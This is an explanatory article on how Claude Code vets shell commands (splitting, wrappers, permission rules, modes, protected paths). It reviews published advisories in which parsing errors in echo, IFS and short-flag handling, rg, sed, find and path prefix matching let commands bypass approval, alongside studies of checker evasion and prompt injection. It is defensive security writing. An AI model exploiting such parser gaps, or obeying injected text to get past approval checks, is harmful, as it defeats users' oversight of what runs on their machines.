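# Claude Code's shell-command checks: the published security advisories of 2025 and 2026

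## How does Claude Code decide whether a shell command needs approval?

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. It works in a terminal, in code editors and in a desktop app. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a failing test. The model then works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To repair the test, the model might run the test suite, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the suite again. Each step is a call to a tool, a function that Claude Code provides to the model and runs when the model calls it.

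Claude Code uses its Bash tool to run shell commands, which are lines of text normally typed into a terminal, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, or `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The commands run with the user's own rights. According to Anthropic's guide, the tool can run "any command you could run", which includes deleting files, installing software and sending data over the network. Anthropic's tools reference explains that each command runs in a separate process, so a variable set by one command is not available to the next, but a successful change of folder carries over if the new folder is inside the project. On macOS and Linux, even file searches normally go through the Bash tool, as `find` and `grep` commands. A task can involve dozens of actions, so an agent that stopped for approval at every one would save the user little work.

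### Why the commands need checking

Anthropic's public advisories on security flaws in Claude Code from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern commands chosen by an outsider, rather than harmful commands the model chooses by mistake. Everything Claude Code reads goes into its context window, the text the model uses to work out its next step. This includes the user's requests, file contents, command output and web pages. A stranger may have written some of that text, and the model may wrongly follow it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. For example, a developer might ask Claude Code to summarise a project from the internet whose introductory file contains a paragraph addressed to AI agents.

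Most of the advisories state that reliable exploitation requires "the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window". The phrase appears in entries in OSV, an open database of software flaws, including *Claude Code echo command allowed bypass of user approval prompt* (2025); *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025), which concerns a search program; and *Claude Code has a Command Injection in find Command* (2026). An attacker who meets this condition needs no account on the victim's machine, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

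The defence against this is the command check, which reads a proposed command and decides whether it runs, needs approval or is refused. The check is ordinary program code, separate from the model. Users can also write instructions to the model, for example in a project file named `CLAUDE.md`, but Anthropic points out that these affect only what the model tries to do, not what Claude Code permits. Likewise, injected text may lead the model to propose a command, but the command still has to pass the check. The check's weakness is that it must work out what the shell will do from little more than the text of the command.

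At the time of the 2025 advisories, Anthropic said that Claude Code would ask for approval before running Bash commands. A suspicious command would need manual approval even if the user had put it on an allowlist, a list of what may run without asking. Commands that matched nothing would need approval by default, and a blocklist, a list of what the software refuses or questions, would stop programs such as `curl` and `wget` from fetching arbitrary web content. The current security page says only that, in Manual mode, where the user approves actions in person, those two programs require approval like any other command that is not on the harmless list.

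### How Claude Code takes a command apart

Anthropic revises the check often, so any description should state which version it covers. Anthropic's late 2026 documentation of the rules covers changes up to version 2.1.292, and its companion page on permission modes goes up to 2.1.311. By 3 December, the newest release listed in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) was 2.1.335.

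In outline, when Claude Code is in Manual mode, it splits a shell command line into its separate commands and removes certain wrappers around them. It compares each command with the user's rules and a built-in list of harmless commands, and examines the files the line would write to. If anything remains unapproved, it asks the user.

Claude Code first splits the line into separate commands, because a shell lets a user join several on one line. Between two commands, `&&` runs the second only if the first succeeded, `|` feeds the output of one into the other, and `;` runs them in turn. A check that looked only at the opening words of such a compound command would approve whatever followed them. Claude Code recognises seven separators: `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and a line break. It runs the line without asking only if every command qualifies, but a rule that blocks a command or requires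 approval for it takes effect if any one command matches, including a command inside a loop or nested within another command. For example, if a user wants to be asked before every `git clean`, which deletes files that the version-control program git does not track, Claude Code still asks when the `git clean` follows a change of folder.

Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully analyse a line, even if a rule allows part of the command. It always asks when a line has more than 10,000 characters, because the analysis cannot parse a line that long.

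A wrapper is a program whose purpose is to run another program. In `timeout 30 npm test`, the `timeout` program runs the tests and stops them if they take longer than thirty seconds. A rule about `npm test` should cover this command too, so Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers before it compares a command with any rule. The set contains `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`; the shell's own `command`, `builtin` and `noglob`; and `xargs` when it has no options of its own.

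Claude Code can also match a rule to a command that starts by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. A rule that allows the command matches only if the variable is one of a known safe group, but a rule that refuses the command or asks for approval matches whatever the variable is.

Users cannot change the list of wrappers, and it omits many programs that run other programs, such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`. A rule that allows everything beginning with `devbox run` therefore allows any command after those words, so Anthropic advises naming the inner command too, as in `devbox run npm test`. For a few other programs of this type, including `watch`, a rule that ends in a wildcard does not prevent the approval prompt, and the user has to approve the exact command.

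### Permission rules

A permission rule sets whether Claude Code allows, asks about or denies a tool or a pattern of commands. Users keep these rules in settings files, which a team can store with its code so that every developer has the same rules. Each rule names a tool and can include a pattern in brackets. `Bash` alone covers every shell command. `Bash(npm run build)` has no wildcard, so it matches only that exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. A pattern that ends in an asterisk is a prefix rule, which covers commands that start with the same text. A space before the asterisk changes which commands the rule matches, as the examples show. Most of the examples come from Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an earlier copy of the same documentation.

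| Rule | Matches | Does not match |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `Bash(npm run build)` | `npm run build` | `npm run build` with anything added |
| `Bash(ls *)` | `ls`, `ls -la` | `lsof`, a different program |
| `Bash(ls*)` | `ls -la`, `lsof` | `pwd` |
| `Bash(git * main)` | `git checkout main`, `git merge main`, `git push origin main` | `git status` |

The last row shows the risk of putting a wildcard in the middle of a rule. The rule's author may have meant to allow merging, but the rule also allows pushing, which publishes the developer's changes. Claude Code now warns at startup when an allow rule has an asterisk before the word that determines what the program does. Some older settings use `:*` as a final wildcard, which means the same as a space followed by an asterisk.

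Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. If one rule denies `Bash(aws *)` and another allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, Claude Code refuses to run `aws s3 ls`. This order makes the outcome easy to predict, and it means developers cannot override an organisation's broad deny rule by adding to the allowlist. A deny rule for `Bash` with no pattern removes the tool from the model's view. A deny rule with a pattern matches only the command as written, and Anthropic cautions that it "isn't a security boundary around the program".

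Organisations that need more than pattern matching can write hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs before asking the user for approval. A hook can block a command, require the user's approval or skip the approval prompt, but deny and ask rules apply whatever the hook returns.

### Commands that run without a rule

Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only and runs without asking. If every `ls` needed a rule or a prompt, users would soon approve things without reading them. Some commands on the list show files or folders (`cat`, `head`, `tail`, `ls`, `pwd`), some search or compare them (`find`, `grep`, `diff`), and some report their size or other details (`du`, `stat`, `wc`). The list also has `cd`, `echo`, `which` and the forms of git that only display information. Users cannot edit the list, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command on it.

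The documentation gives more space to the exceptions than to the list itself. `find` normally looks for files, but it has options that delete them, and a shell can expand an unquoted pattern such as `*` into something that looks like an option. Claude Code therefore asks for approval before running `find` with an unquoted pattern. `ps`, which lists running programs, needs no approval except in the form that also prints their environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. On Windows, Claude Code asks before running a command that mentions a network path, because just looking up the path can send the user's Windows credentials to another computer.

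Claude Code also checks combinations of commands. `cd` and `git status` are each harmless, but a line that changes to a different folder and then runs git there needs approval, because git can execute scripts it finds in the new folder. According to the earlier copy of the documentation, every combination of `cd` and git needed approval. According to the current version, a `cd` into the folder the session is already in is exempt.

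In all these exceptions, a program's name doesn't reliably indicate what it will do, and Anthropic is still adding more. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the Bash tool has required approval since 6 November 2026 for `which`, a program that reports where another program is installed, when it is run with any option outside a short approved set.

### Files that a command writes or reads

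A harmless command can still write to a file if the line sends its output there. For example, `git status > notes.txt` replaces the contents of `notes.txt` with git's report. A rule or read-only listing that covers `git status` doesn't cover writing to the file, so Claude Code checks the file separately, as if the model had asked to edit it directly. It compares the path with the user's rules on editing and with the working directories, which are the folder where the session started and any others the user has added. Writing outside these directories needs approval.

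This part of the check has covered files that a command reads with `<` since version 2.1.257, and files that `tee` writes since version 2.1.269. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic extended the path checks for `cp` and `mv`, which copy and move files, to commands that name these programs by their location on disk.

Claude Code gives some paths extra protection even inside the project, including git's own folder, the folder with Claude Code's settings and the files that a shell runs when it starts. Changes to these could affect how the machine or the agent behaves later. Claude Code checks for protected paths before it consults the allow rules in the settings files, so those rules cannot approve a write to them in advance. Allow rules also cannot approve the deletion commands `rm` and `rmdir` when the target is the home folder, the working folder or the root of the disk. Anthropic acknowledges that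 the check on deletions can miss some commands.

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another file or folder, so a path that appears to be inside the project can lead outside it. When applying its file rules, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file the link leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

The path check covers only the files that Claude Code can identify from the command line. If a command runs a Python script that opens a file, the file rules do not apply to that access. Anthropic previously stated on its security page that Claude Code could write only to its starting folder and subfolders, and called this a clear security boundary. Anthropic now describes the boundary as a permission prompt and adds that a Bash command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can. Confining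 an approved command to a folder requires the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces.

### The permission prompt

If none of these stages approves or refuses a command, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, asking the user to approve the command before it runs. For a test run, it displays the command `npm test` with a short description and asks whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts of the same kind, switch to auto mode (in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place), or refuse.

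If the user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Claude Code writes a new allow rule into a settings file in the project, normally `.claude/settings.local.json`. The rule applies to every later session anywhere in that repository, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. The option on the screen shows the rule. For example, `npm test *` covers the tests with any arguments added. For a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, rather than one rule for the whole line. It does not offer the option when the prompt cannot show everything that the rule would allow.

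The line `git status && npm test` illustrates how the stages work together. It reports which files have changed and then runs the project's tests. Suppose the only rule in the settings allows `Bash(npm test)` and the session is in Manual mode.

1. Claude Code splits the line at `&&` into `git status` and `npm test`. Neither part has a wrapper.
2. No deny or ask rule matches either part.
3. `npm test` matches the allow rule. `git status` matches no rule, but it is on the read-only list.
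4. The line writes to no file by redirection, so there is no path to check.
5. Both parts qualify, and the line runs without a prompt.

Without the rule, `git status` would still qualify but `npm test` would not, so Claude Code would prompt for the whole line. If the user then chose not to be asked again, Claude Code would save a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` never needed one. From then on it would recognise `npm test` whatever came before the `&&`, but the other commands would still have to qualify separately. For example, `npm install && npm test` would cause a prompt, since installing packages is not a read-only action and no rule allows it. An ask rule for `git status` would also cause a prompt, even though the command is harmless and a rule allows `npm test`.

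`npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define under that name. The allow rule does not check what the script does, and it still applies if someone changes the script.

### Permission modes

The prompt is the last stage in Manual mode, but users can choose a different permission mode to change how much Claude Code does without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what each of the six modes allows.

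| Mode | What happens without a prompt |
| :-- | :-- |
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | Claude Code reads files in the project and runs read-only commands. |
| `acceptEdits` | It also edits files and runs common file commands, such as `mkdir` and `mv`, in the working directories. |
| `plan` | It explores and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. |
| `auto` | A classifier model, in place of the user, reviews most actions. |
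| `dontAsk` | It runs read-only commands and whatever the rules allow, and refuses anything that would bring up a prompt. |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. |

Deny rules block commands in all six modes, while allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions`, which already allows almost everything. Manual was the built-in starting mode for every user before version 2.1.228. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change to auto mode for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions, and since version 2.1.283 auto mode has been the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans. The 2025 advisories date from the earlier period, when most users relied on the command check and the prompt that followed it. The check still matters in auto mode, because allow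 rules and the read-only list settle many commands before the classifier reviews anything.

### Advisories, CVE numbers and fixed versions

When somebody finds a way past one of these checks, Anthropic publishes an advisory on Claude Code's GitHub page that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Each advisory has an identifier that begins with GHSA. The flaw usually also receives a CVE number, which other databases use too, so readers can tell when two notices concern the same flaw. For example, OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) links GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj to CVE-2025-55284. The entry gives a publication date of 18 August 2025 and a severity of 7.1 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for scoring flaws.

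The fixed version is the first release without the flaw. For the same CVE number, Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command* lists versions before 1.0.4 as vulnerable, so 1.0.4 is the fixed version. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory (2025), users with automatic updates received the fix after its release, and Anthropic had forced everyone on a version older than 1.0.24 to update. Users who update by hand have to compare their installed version, which `claude --version` prints, with the fixed one.

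## Why did the check for harmless commands misread some of them?

After the command check parses a proposed command and passes it as read-only, a shell parses the same text again and runs it. The check is reliable only if both parse the text the same way, including where each word ends, where each command ends and which program starts. If they differ, the shell runs a different command from the one Claude Code approved. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight other coding agents that work this way, traces many failures to this double parsing.

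### From text to a running program

The command `cat "meeting notes.txt"` prints a file called `meeting notes.txt`. Without the quotation marks, the shell splits the name at the space, and `cat` looks for two files, `meeting` and `notes.txt`. A check that split every line at its spaces would wrongly find two file names in the quoted version too. That mistake is harmless, but a check that miscounts words can also take an option for part of a file name, or miss the point where one command stops and another begins.

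Variables make it harder to count the words a command receives. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) gives an example from a folder with three files, `a`, `b` and `c`. With the variable `x` set to `a b`, `ls $x` lists two files, while `ls "$x"` fails because no file is named `a b`. The number of words `ls` receives depends on the quotation marks and on the value of `x`, which appears in neither command, even though both seem to have a single item after `ls`.

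Bash, the most widely used shell, takes these steps in a fixed order. According to GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, it first splits the line into words and operators, following the quotation marks, and groups them into commands. It then carries out expansions, which replace shorthand with what it stands for: `~` becomes the user's home folder, `$x` the value of `x`, and `*.txt` the names of the matching files. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions* adds that Bash splits words again after filling in the variables, and removes the quotation marks last. The Open Group (2024), which publishes the POSIX standard for shells, describes the same sequence, in which expansion produces the command's name as well as its arguments. So the shell may not determine which program to start until after expansion, when a reader of the text would already have decided which program it was.

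What a command does depends partly on things outside its text. `ls *.txt` matches different files in different folders. An alias, a shorthand that users define, can make a familiar word start an unfamiliar program. Claude Code treats `which` as a read-only command, but a developer's own configuration might give that word another meaning. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed the Bash tool's shell to clear any alias or function called `which` that it inherits, so that the word starts the program the check was written for. The fix did not change how the check reads the command's text.

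Shells also differ from one another. Greenberg and Blatt compared their own model of the shell with seven existing shells and found bugs in four of them, including Bash, as well as in the POSIX standard and its official test suite. They counted 70 places relevant to the shell where the standard leaves a behaviour "unspecified". Claude Code can run commands in zsh as well as Bash, so a check that matched one of them perfectly could still be wrong about the other.

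### Programs that do more than read

Even a check that splits a command into words exactly as the shell does can approve something harmful, because many programs that normally only read files have options that write or delete files or start other programs. For example, `find` normally just searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it also deletes the ones it finds. A check that doesn't know what `-delete` does can split that command correctly and still approve it.

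Li measured the two problems separately. For each test command, Li ran the vendor's unmodified checker, then ran the command in Bash inside an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. A checker failed a test when it approved a command that did something the policy forbade. One group of tests had 55 commands that used only programs the policy listed as safe for inspecting files, and the harm came from their options, settings or arguments. All eight checkers approved some of these commands, with totals ranging from 9 to 47. Li didn't test Claude Code, and left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, so the results show how hard the task is but not how well Claude Code would do.

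### Unsafe approvals and needless prompts

A check can err by making an unsafe approval, which lets a harmful command run without asking the user, or a needless prompt, which asks the user about a harmless command. Prompting for every command would prevent all unsafe approvals but make the check useless, while never prompting would prevent all needless prompts.

Only unsafe approvals lead to advisories, but needless prompts can also weaken security. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) cite a 93 per cent approval rate for permission requests and conclude that many people no longer read them. The figure alone can't prove that, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Still, the risk gives vendors a reason beyond convenience to cut prompts.

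Anthropic has worked on both errors, asking too often and asking too rarely, sometimes in the same week. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.111 stopped asking about read-only commands that contain a file pattern, such as `ls *.ts`. Version 2.1.113, released a day later, made Claude Code ask about certain uses of `find` that an allow rule had previously covered. An August 2025 release note had announced both better command validation and fewer false security warnings.

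### Listing what is safe or what is dangerous

A check can judge a command's options with an allowlist or a blocklist. With an allowlist, it approves `find` only when every option is on a list of harmless ones, and otherwise asks the user. With a blocklist, it asks only when it sees `-delete` or another option known to be dangerous. If the designer overlooks an option, or a new version of the program adds one, the allowlist produces a needless prompt, which somebody will report within days. The blocklist produces an unsafe approval, which may go unnoticed until an attacker or a researcher looks for it.

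Chen and Lin studied how often blocklists are complete, using 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had written for coding agents and published on GitHub, with 13,332 rules in all. For each list, a language model inferred which file operations the developer wanted to prevent and proposed other commands that would achieve the same thing. The researchers then tested those commands in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists did not fully block the operations they were meant to prevent. Completing a list would have required 217 more commands on average. The developers had forgotten some little-known programs and had left out others on purpose because they also have ordinary uses.

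These were lists of whole commands, written mostly by people who don't write security software professionally, so they provide little direct evidence about a vendor's list of options for one program. But Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list that Anthropic maintains. In auto mode, Claude Code has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as `python` and `bash`, and sends them to the classifier even if the user has a rule allowing them. The list omitted at least one standard Linux program that can also run arbitrary code.

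An allowlist can approve unsafe commands if it includes too much, just as a denylist can if it forbids too little. OSV's entry for CVE-2025-55284 attributes the vulnerability to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". If the vendor forgets to list a command, an allowlist still requires approval for it, whereas a denylist lets it run.

### Patterns and parsers

The check also needs a way to find the options in the text. The simplest is a pattern, which describes characters to look for, such as a semicolon between two commands. Patterns ignore the command's structure, so they can misread it. In `echo "build; test"`, the semicolon is part of the text to print, and a pattern that splits there turns one command into two. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell runs `date`, a command inside the quotation marks, before it runs `echo`, and a pattern that skips quoted text misses it. Each mistake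 can be fixed separately, but the fixes multiply and begin to interfere with one another. Anthropic calls permission rules "fragile" if they try to constrain a command's arguments by pattern. For instance, a rule meant to allow `curl` for GitHub addresses doesn't match the same download if an option comes before the address.

A full parser reads the line according to the shell's grammar and builds a tree that records each command, its words, what the quotation marks enclose and which commands are nested inside others. It can also detect when a line doesn't fit the grammar, so the check can prompt the user about it. Claude Code prompts the user about lines it can't analyse, including a line that ends in `&&` with nothing after it, if only an allow rule would have approved that line.

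Li's results show how much a parser helps and where it stops helping. For each of the eight agents, the table gives the share of 405 tricky combinations of shell grammar and the share of the 55 commands with harmful options that the checker wrongly approved, and the share of 161 harmless commands that it would have asked about.

| Agent | How the checker reads a line | Grammar cases approved | Option cases approved | Harmless commands questioned |
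| :-- | :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Roo Code | Rewrites the text, then splits it into words | 55.8% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Cline | Patterns and word checks | 44.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen Code | Parser | 54.6% | 85.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini CLI | Parser | 4.0% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | Parser | 3.7% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Continue | Parser | 3.7% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Codex CLI | Parser | 3.0% | 70.9% | 23.0% |
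| Mistral Vibe | Parser | 1.5% | 36.4% | 17.4% |

Most of the agents with a parser approved 4 per cent or less of the grammar cases, while the two without one approved roughly half. Qwen Code is the exception, and Li found a flaw in it that has little to do with parsing. Its check correctly decided to ask about nested commands, but a later stage let a user's allow rule override that decision. A parser helped far less with harmful options. Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Codex CLI parsed the grammar almost perfectly and still approved more than 70 per cent of those cases. Asking more often didn't guarantee safety either, since Codex CLI asked about more harmless commands than any other agent and did little better on options than Gemini CLI. Li chose the cases to break checkers, so the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

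A parser can also have bugs of its own. Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe both rely on tree-sitter-bash, a freely available parser for Bash. Li found a defect in it that made two commands on separate lines look like one, so rules that forbade the second command were never applied to it.

### Five flaws, in the order of their fixes

Between versions 1.0.20 and 2.0.72, Anthropic fixed five published flaws in which Claude Code ran a command that should have needed approval, or let a supposedly read-only command write. Each advisory gives a general cause but no technical detail.

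`echo` prints the text that follows it, so it seems the safest command to run without asking. CVE-2025-54795, fixed in version 1.0.20, let an untrusted command run without the permission prompt. OSV's title for the flaw names `echo`, and its description attributes the flaw to "an error in command parsing". `echo` cannot start another program, so the check very probably treated a line as a plain `echo` command when it contained something else for the shell to run. OSV classifies the flaw as operating-system command injection, the standard category for software that passes outside text to a shell without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning there. The entry does not describe any change of design.

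CVE-2025-66032, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.93, gives the most specific cause of the five. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) attributes it to errors in parsing commands "related to $IFS and short CLI flags". The shell variable `IFS` holds the characters at which the shell splits the results of an expansion into words, normally the space, the tab and the line break. A check that splits commands only at ordinary spaces can miss these word breaks. Short flags are single-letter options that can be written in several ways. `ls -la` means the same as `ls -l -a`, and `head -n5 notes.txt` the same as `head -n 5 notes.txt`. To read them correctly, the check must identify which letters take a value in each program, and whether the next word is that value or a separate argument. Otherwise, it may evaluate the wrong word.

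This flaw let an attacker get past the test for read-only commands and run any code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) places it in two categories, command injection and improper validation of input. Neither entry explains how the flaw was fixed. Anthropic's current documentation has a rule relevant to the half of the flaw that involves `IFS`. Claude Code asks before running a command that sets, unsets or loops over special shell variables, including `IFS`, even if the rest of the command is read-only. The documentation doesn't connect this rule to the advisory, and Anthropic may have added it for other reasons.

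CVE-2025-58764, fixed in version 1.0.105, involved `rg`, a fast program for searching text in files. As with `echo`, the OSV description says that an error in command parsing made it possible to bypass the prompt and run an untrusted command. This suggests the same broad assumption, that the check had correctly identified what the shell would run. But `rg` has many more options than `echo`, and Li found that search programs can start other programs through their options. The entry doesn't make clear whether the check misread the shell's grammar or the options of `rg`, though it classifies the flaw as code injection rather than operating-system command injection.

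To judge a `sed` command, the check had to understand `sed`'s scripting language as well as the shell's. `sed` edits text according to a short script that the user supplies as an argument. For example, `sed -n '1,5p' notes.txt` prints the first five lines of a file. A parser of the shell's grammar treats the script as one quoted word, so it cannot tell whether the script only prints text or also writes to files. GitHub Advisory Database's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has Sed Command Validation Bypass that Allows Arbitrary File Writes* (2025) attributes CVE-2025-64755 to an error in parsing `sed` commands. Because of this error, a command that the check passed as read-only could write to any file on the machine. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.31. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-25723,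 as a failure to validate `sed` in combination with `echo`.

Other vendors also have trouble with `sed`. Seven of the eight checkers in Li's study approved a test case that hid a forbidden action inside a `sed` script, including Mistral Vibe's, which has special checks for fifteen programs. Li's remedy was to have `sed` check the script itself, using a mode that rejects scripts that access other files or run commands.

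Version 2.0.72 fixed CVE-2026-24887, the last of the five. OSV records that an error in command parsing let untrusted commands run "through the find command". `find` has documented options that run a program on every file it finds, so a check can safely treat `find` as read-only only if it recognises every way of writing those options. In this case Anthropic documented a later change of design, though it doesn't name the advisory as the reason. Since version 2.1.113, a general allow rule for `find` has no longer approved the options that run commands or delete files. The current documentation also excludes options that write files and one that reads the list of places to search from a file. A user can avoid the prompt by allowing one exact command that contains no asterisk. This change is broader than repairing one misreading, because it removes a whole group of options from the pattern rules.

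### Why the same kind of error came back

Five different outside parties reported the five flaws to Anthropic: the security firms Cymulate, GMO Flatt Security and SpecterOps, NVIDIA's AI red team, and a researcher on the reporting platform HackerOne. If several people search independently and keep finding different flaws, there are probably many more. If one bad function had caused all five, the reports should have converged on it.

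One explanation is that Anthropic built the check badly. Anthropic describes the misreadings as parsing errors, which are ordinary programming mistakes. By 2025 it was also well known that two programs can read the same input differently. Li cites earlier work on network intrusion detectors and web servers, where attackers had long exploited such differences. Four of the five titles or descriptions name a single program, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic was repairing the check one command at a time. Each fix would then protect against the reported case but not against similar problems with other programs.

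Li's ShellPlan is the strongest evidence that a better design was possible. It parses a line once into a plan, checks the plan, and then starts the programs itself, so no shell reads the text a second time. It accepts only a limited part of Bash's grammar and, for 20 common programs, only options on an allowlist. It approved none of 4,174 harmful test commands. An earlier prototype without the option allowlists still approved 32 of the 55 option cases, so parsing the line only once wasn't enough by itself.

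The other explanation is that the task has no complete solution, so any vendor would have had a similar record. Li counted 58 advisories about bypassed shell approval in ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, between July 2025 and October 2026, and another 113 in the open-source agent OpenClaw. When Li replayed 33 working cases from published advisories against the eight checkers, the best checker approved 2 and the worst approved 21. So developers at several companies had made these mistakes, and some were still making them after the cases were public.

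ShellPlan had faults of its own. Li's first audit found 15, 8 of them security problems, and the second found 18 more, 6 of them security problems. In the first round the tool was also wrong about whether 9 options take the next word as their value, an easy mistake to make with short flags. The final version passed, but it would have asked about 7.5 per cent of the harmless commands in the table's test, and it accepted only 28.5 per cent of a separate collection of 1,523 Bash commands. It can't handle `cd`, and it approved none of 108 read-only steps from an agent that begins every command with `cd`. Six leading models still finished all their standard programming tasks under these restrictions, because they rewrote the commands the tool refused. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 tasks, down from 33 without any check.

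Even a perfect parser could not always tell whether a command is harmless. Computer scientists proved long ago that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will ever write a file. A check can avoid unsafe approvals by asking the user whenever it is unsure, but some of those prompts will be needless, and it will often be unsure about commands that run a project's own code. Li's guarantee leaves out `npm` for this reason. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a command that has different effects in different projects, although an approver who sees only the text has the same information in each case.

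Because of the limit, some prompts will always be needed, but it doesn't account for the five flaws, none of which the advisories attribute to code hidden in a project. The check misread the shell's grammar and well-documented programs, and Li's work suggests that a check can do much better there if it prompts more often. Such flaws were likely to recur because Claude Code approved as much as possible from a command's text and then gave the same text to a shell, so the check had to handle the options, and sometimes the language, of every program on the read-only list. Anthropic has since moved towards prompting more often. Its November 2026 rule for `which`, a program that does almost nothing, amounts to an allowlist of options.

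*Shall We Approve?* proposes observing a command's effects instead of predicting them. Its system, CAPER, runs the command in a container and then decides whether to keep the result or restore the container to its earlier state. This removes the need to guess what a script contains. However, every session needs a container, and restoring files cannot recall data that a command has already sent over the network, so such a system needs some other control on connections.

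## Why did the limits on folders fail?

Even when Claude Code correctly identifies the program that a command starts, it has to work out which files the program will touch. `cp draft.txt final.txt` makes a copy inside the project, but with another destination `cp` could overwrite a file that the shell runs at startup. The command check therefore requires approval for writing outside the working directories and for writing to certain protected folders, even those inside the project. Four advisories describe ways to bypass these limits. Anthropic fixed these flaws between versions 0.2.111 and 2.0.74.

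### What the limits protect

The limit on working directories covers writing and some reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before its own file-reading tools open anything outside those directories. Read-only shell commands such as `cat` can read more widely unless the user restricts them through the sandbox, so for the Bash tool the limit applies mostly to writing.

This limit is an allowlist of folders where Claude Code may write. Protected folders need a blocklist because many of them lie inside the allowed folders. If Anthropic forgets to blocklist a sensitive folder inside the project, Claude Code treats it like any other folder.

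Besides git's own folder, Anthropic currently protects the folders where code editors keep their settings (`.vscode`, `.idea`), those of several build tools and package managers, and more than thirty individual files. Many of these can make another program run code. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic added to the list `remote-settings.json`, the stored copy of an organisation's settings, and any settings file that a user names when starting Claude Code.

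The list also includes `.claude`, the folder with Claude Code's own settings. These settings contain the permission rules and the hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set points. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains that hooks run automatically on the user's machine with the user's permissions. A typical hook reformats a file after each edit. Anthropic's guide to hooks notes that they can also run when a session starts.

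A write to `.claude` can therefore do damage later. A new hook runs by itself the next time its event occurs, and a new allow rule approves commands that the model has not yet proposed, whereas a bad line in a source file does nothing until somebody runs that code. For example, according to stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a list of published flaws, CVE-2026-25725 let malicious code inside the sandbox create a missing settings file, whose hooks would run outside the sandbox after a restart.

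In September 2026, Anthropic documented that Claude Code asks the user before writing to a protected folder in Manual and `acceptEdits` modes, sends the write to the classifier in auto mode, refuses it in `dontAsk` and allows it in `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic said the protection was meant to prevent "accidental corruption" of git's data and Claude's configuration. The advisories are about deliberate writes, which are harder to stop because an attacker can look for a form of a command that the check misreads.

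### Comparing two paths

Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in `/home/ana/app`, and the model proposes a command that touches `/home/ana/app-old/notes.txt`. The simplest test of whether the file is inside the working folder is to check if its path begins with the folder's path. This file passes that test, but `app-old` is a separate folder next to `app`, and Ana has not given Claude Code access to it. The test gives the wrong answer because it compares characters instead of whole folder names.

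Claude Code had this flaw, which is recorded as CVE-2025-54794. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) attributes it to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". A canonical path is the single full form of a path, without shortcuts. The flaw gave access to files outside the working folder. Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported it, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111, when Claude Code was still a research preview.

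A correct comparison has three steps:

1. Resolve both paths to their full form. A relative path such as `src/main.js` gets the current folder in front of it, each `..` moves up one folder, and a symbolic link gives way to the place it points to.
2. Split both paths at the slashes.
3. Compare them name by name. The file is inside the folder only if every name in the folder's path matches the name in the same position in the file's path.

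For Ana's file, this means comparing `home`, `ana`, `app` with `home`, `ana`, `app-old`, `notes.txt`. The third names differ, so the file is outside the working folder. The table applies both tests to four paths, with `/home/ana/app` as both the working folder and the current folder.

| Path in the command | Begins with `/home/ana/app`? | Resolved path | Inside the folder? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
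| `/home/ana/app/src/main.js` | Yes | The same | Yes |
| `/home/ana/app-old/notes.txt` | Yes | The same | No |
| `/home/ana/app/../photos/list.txt` | Yes | `/home/ana/photos/list.txt` | No |
| `src/main.js` | No | `/home/ana/app/src/main.js` | Yes |

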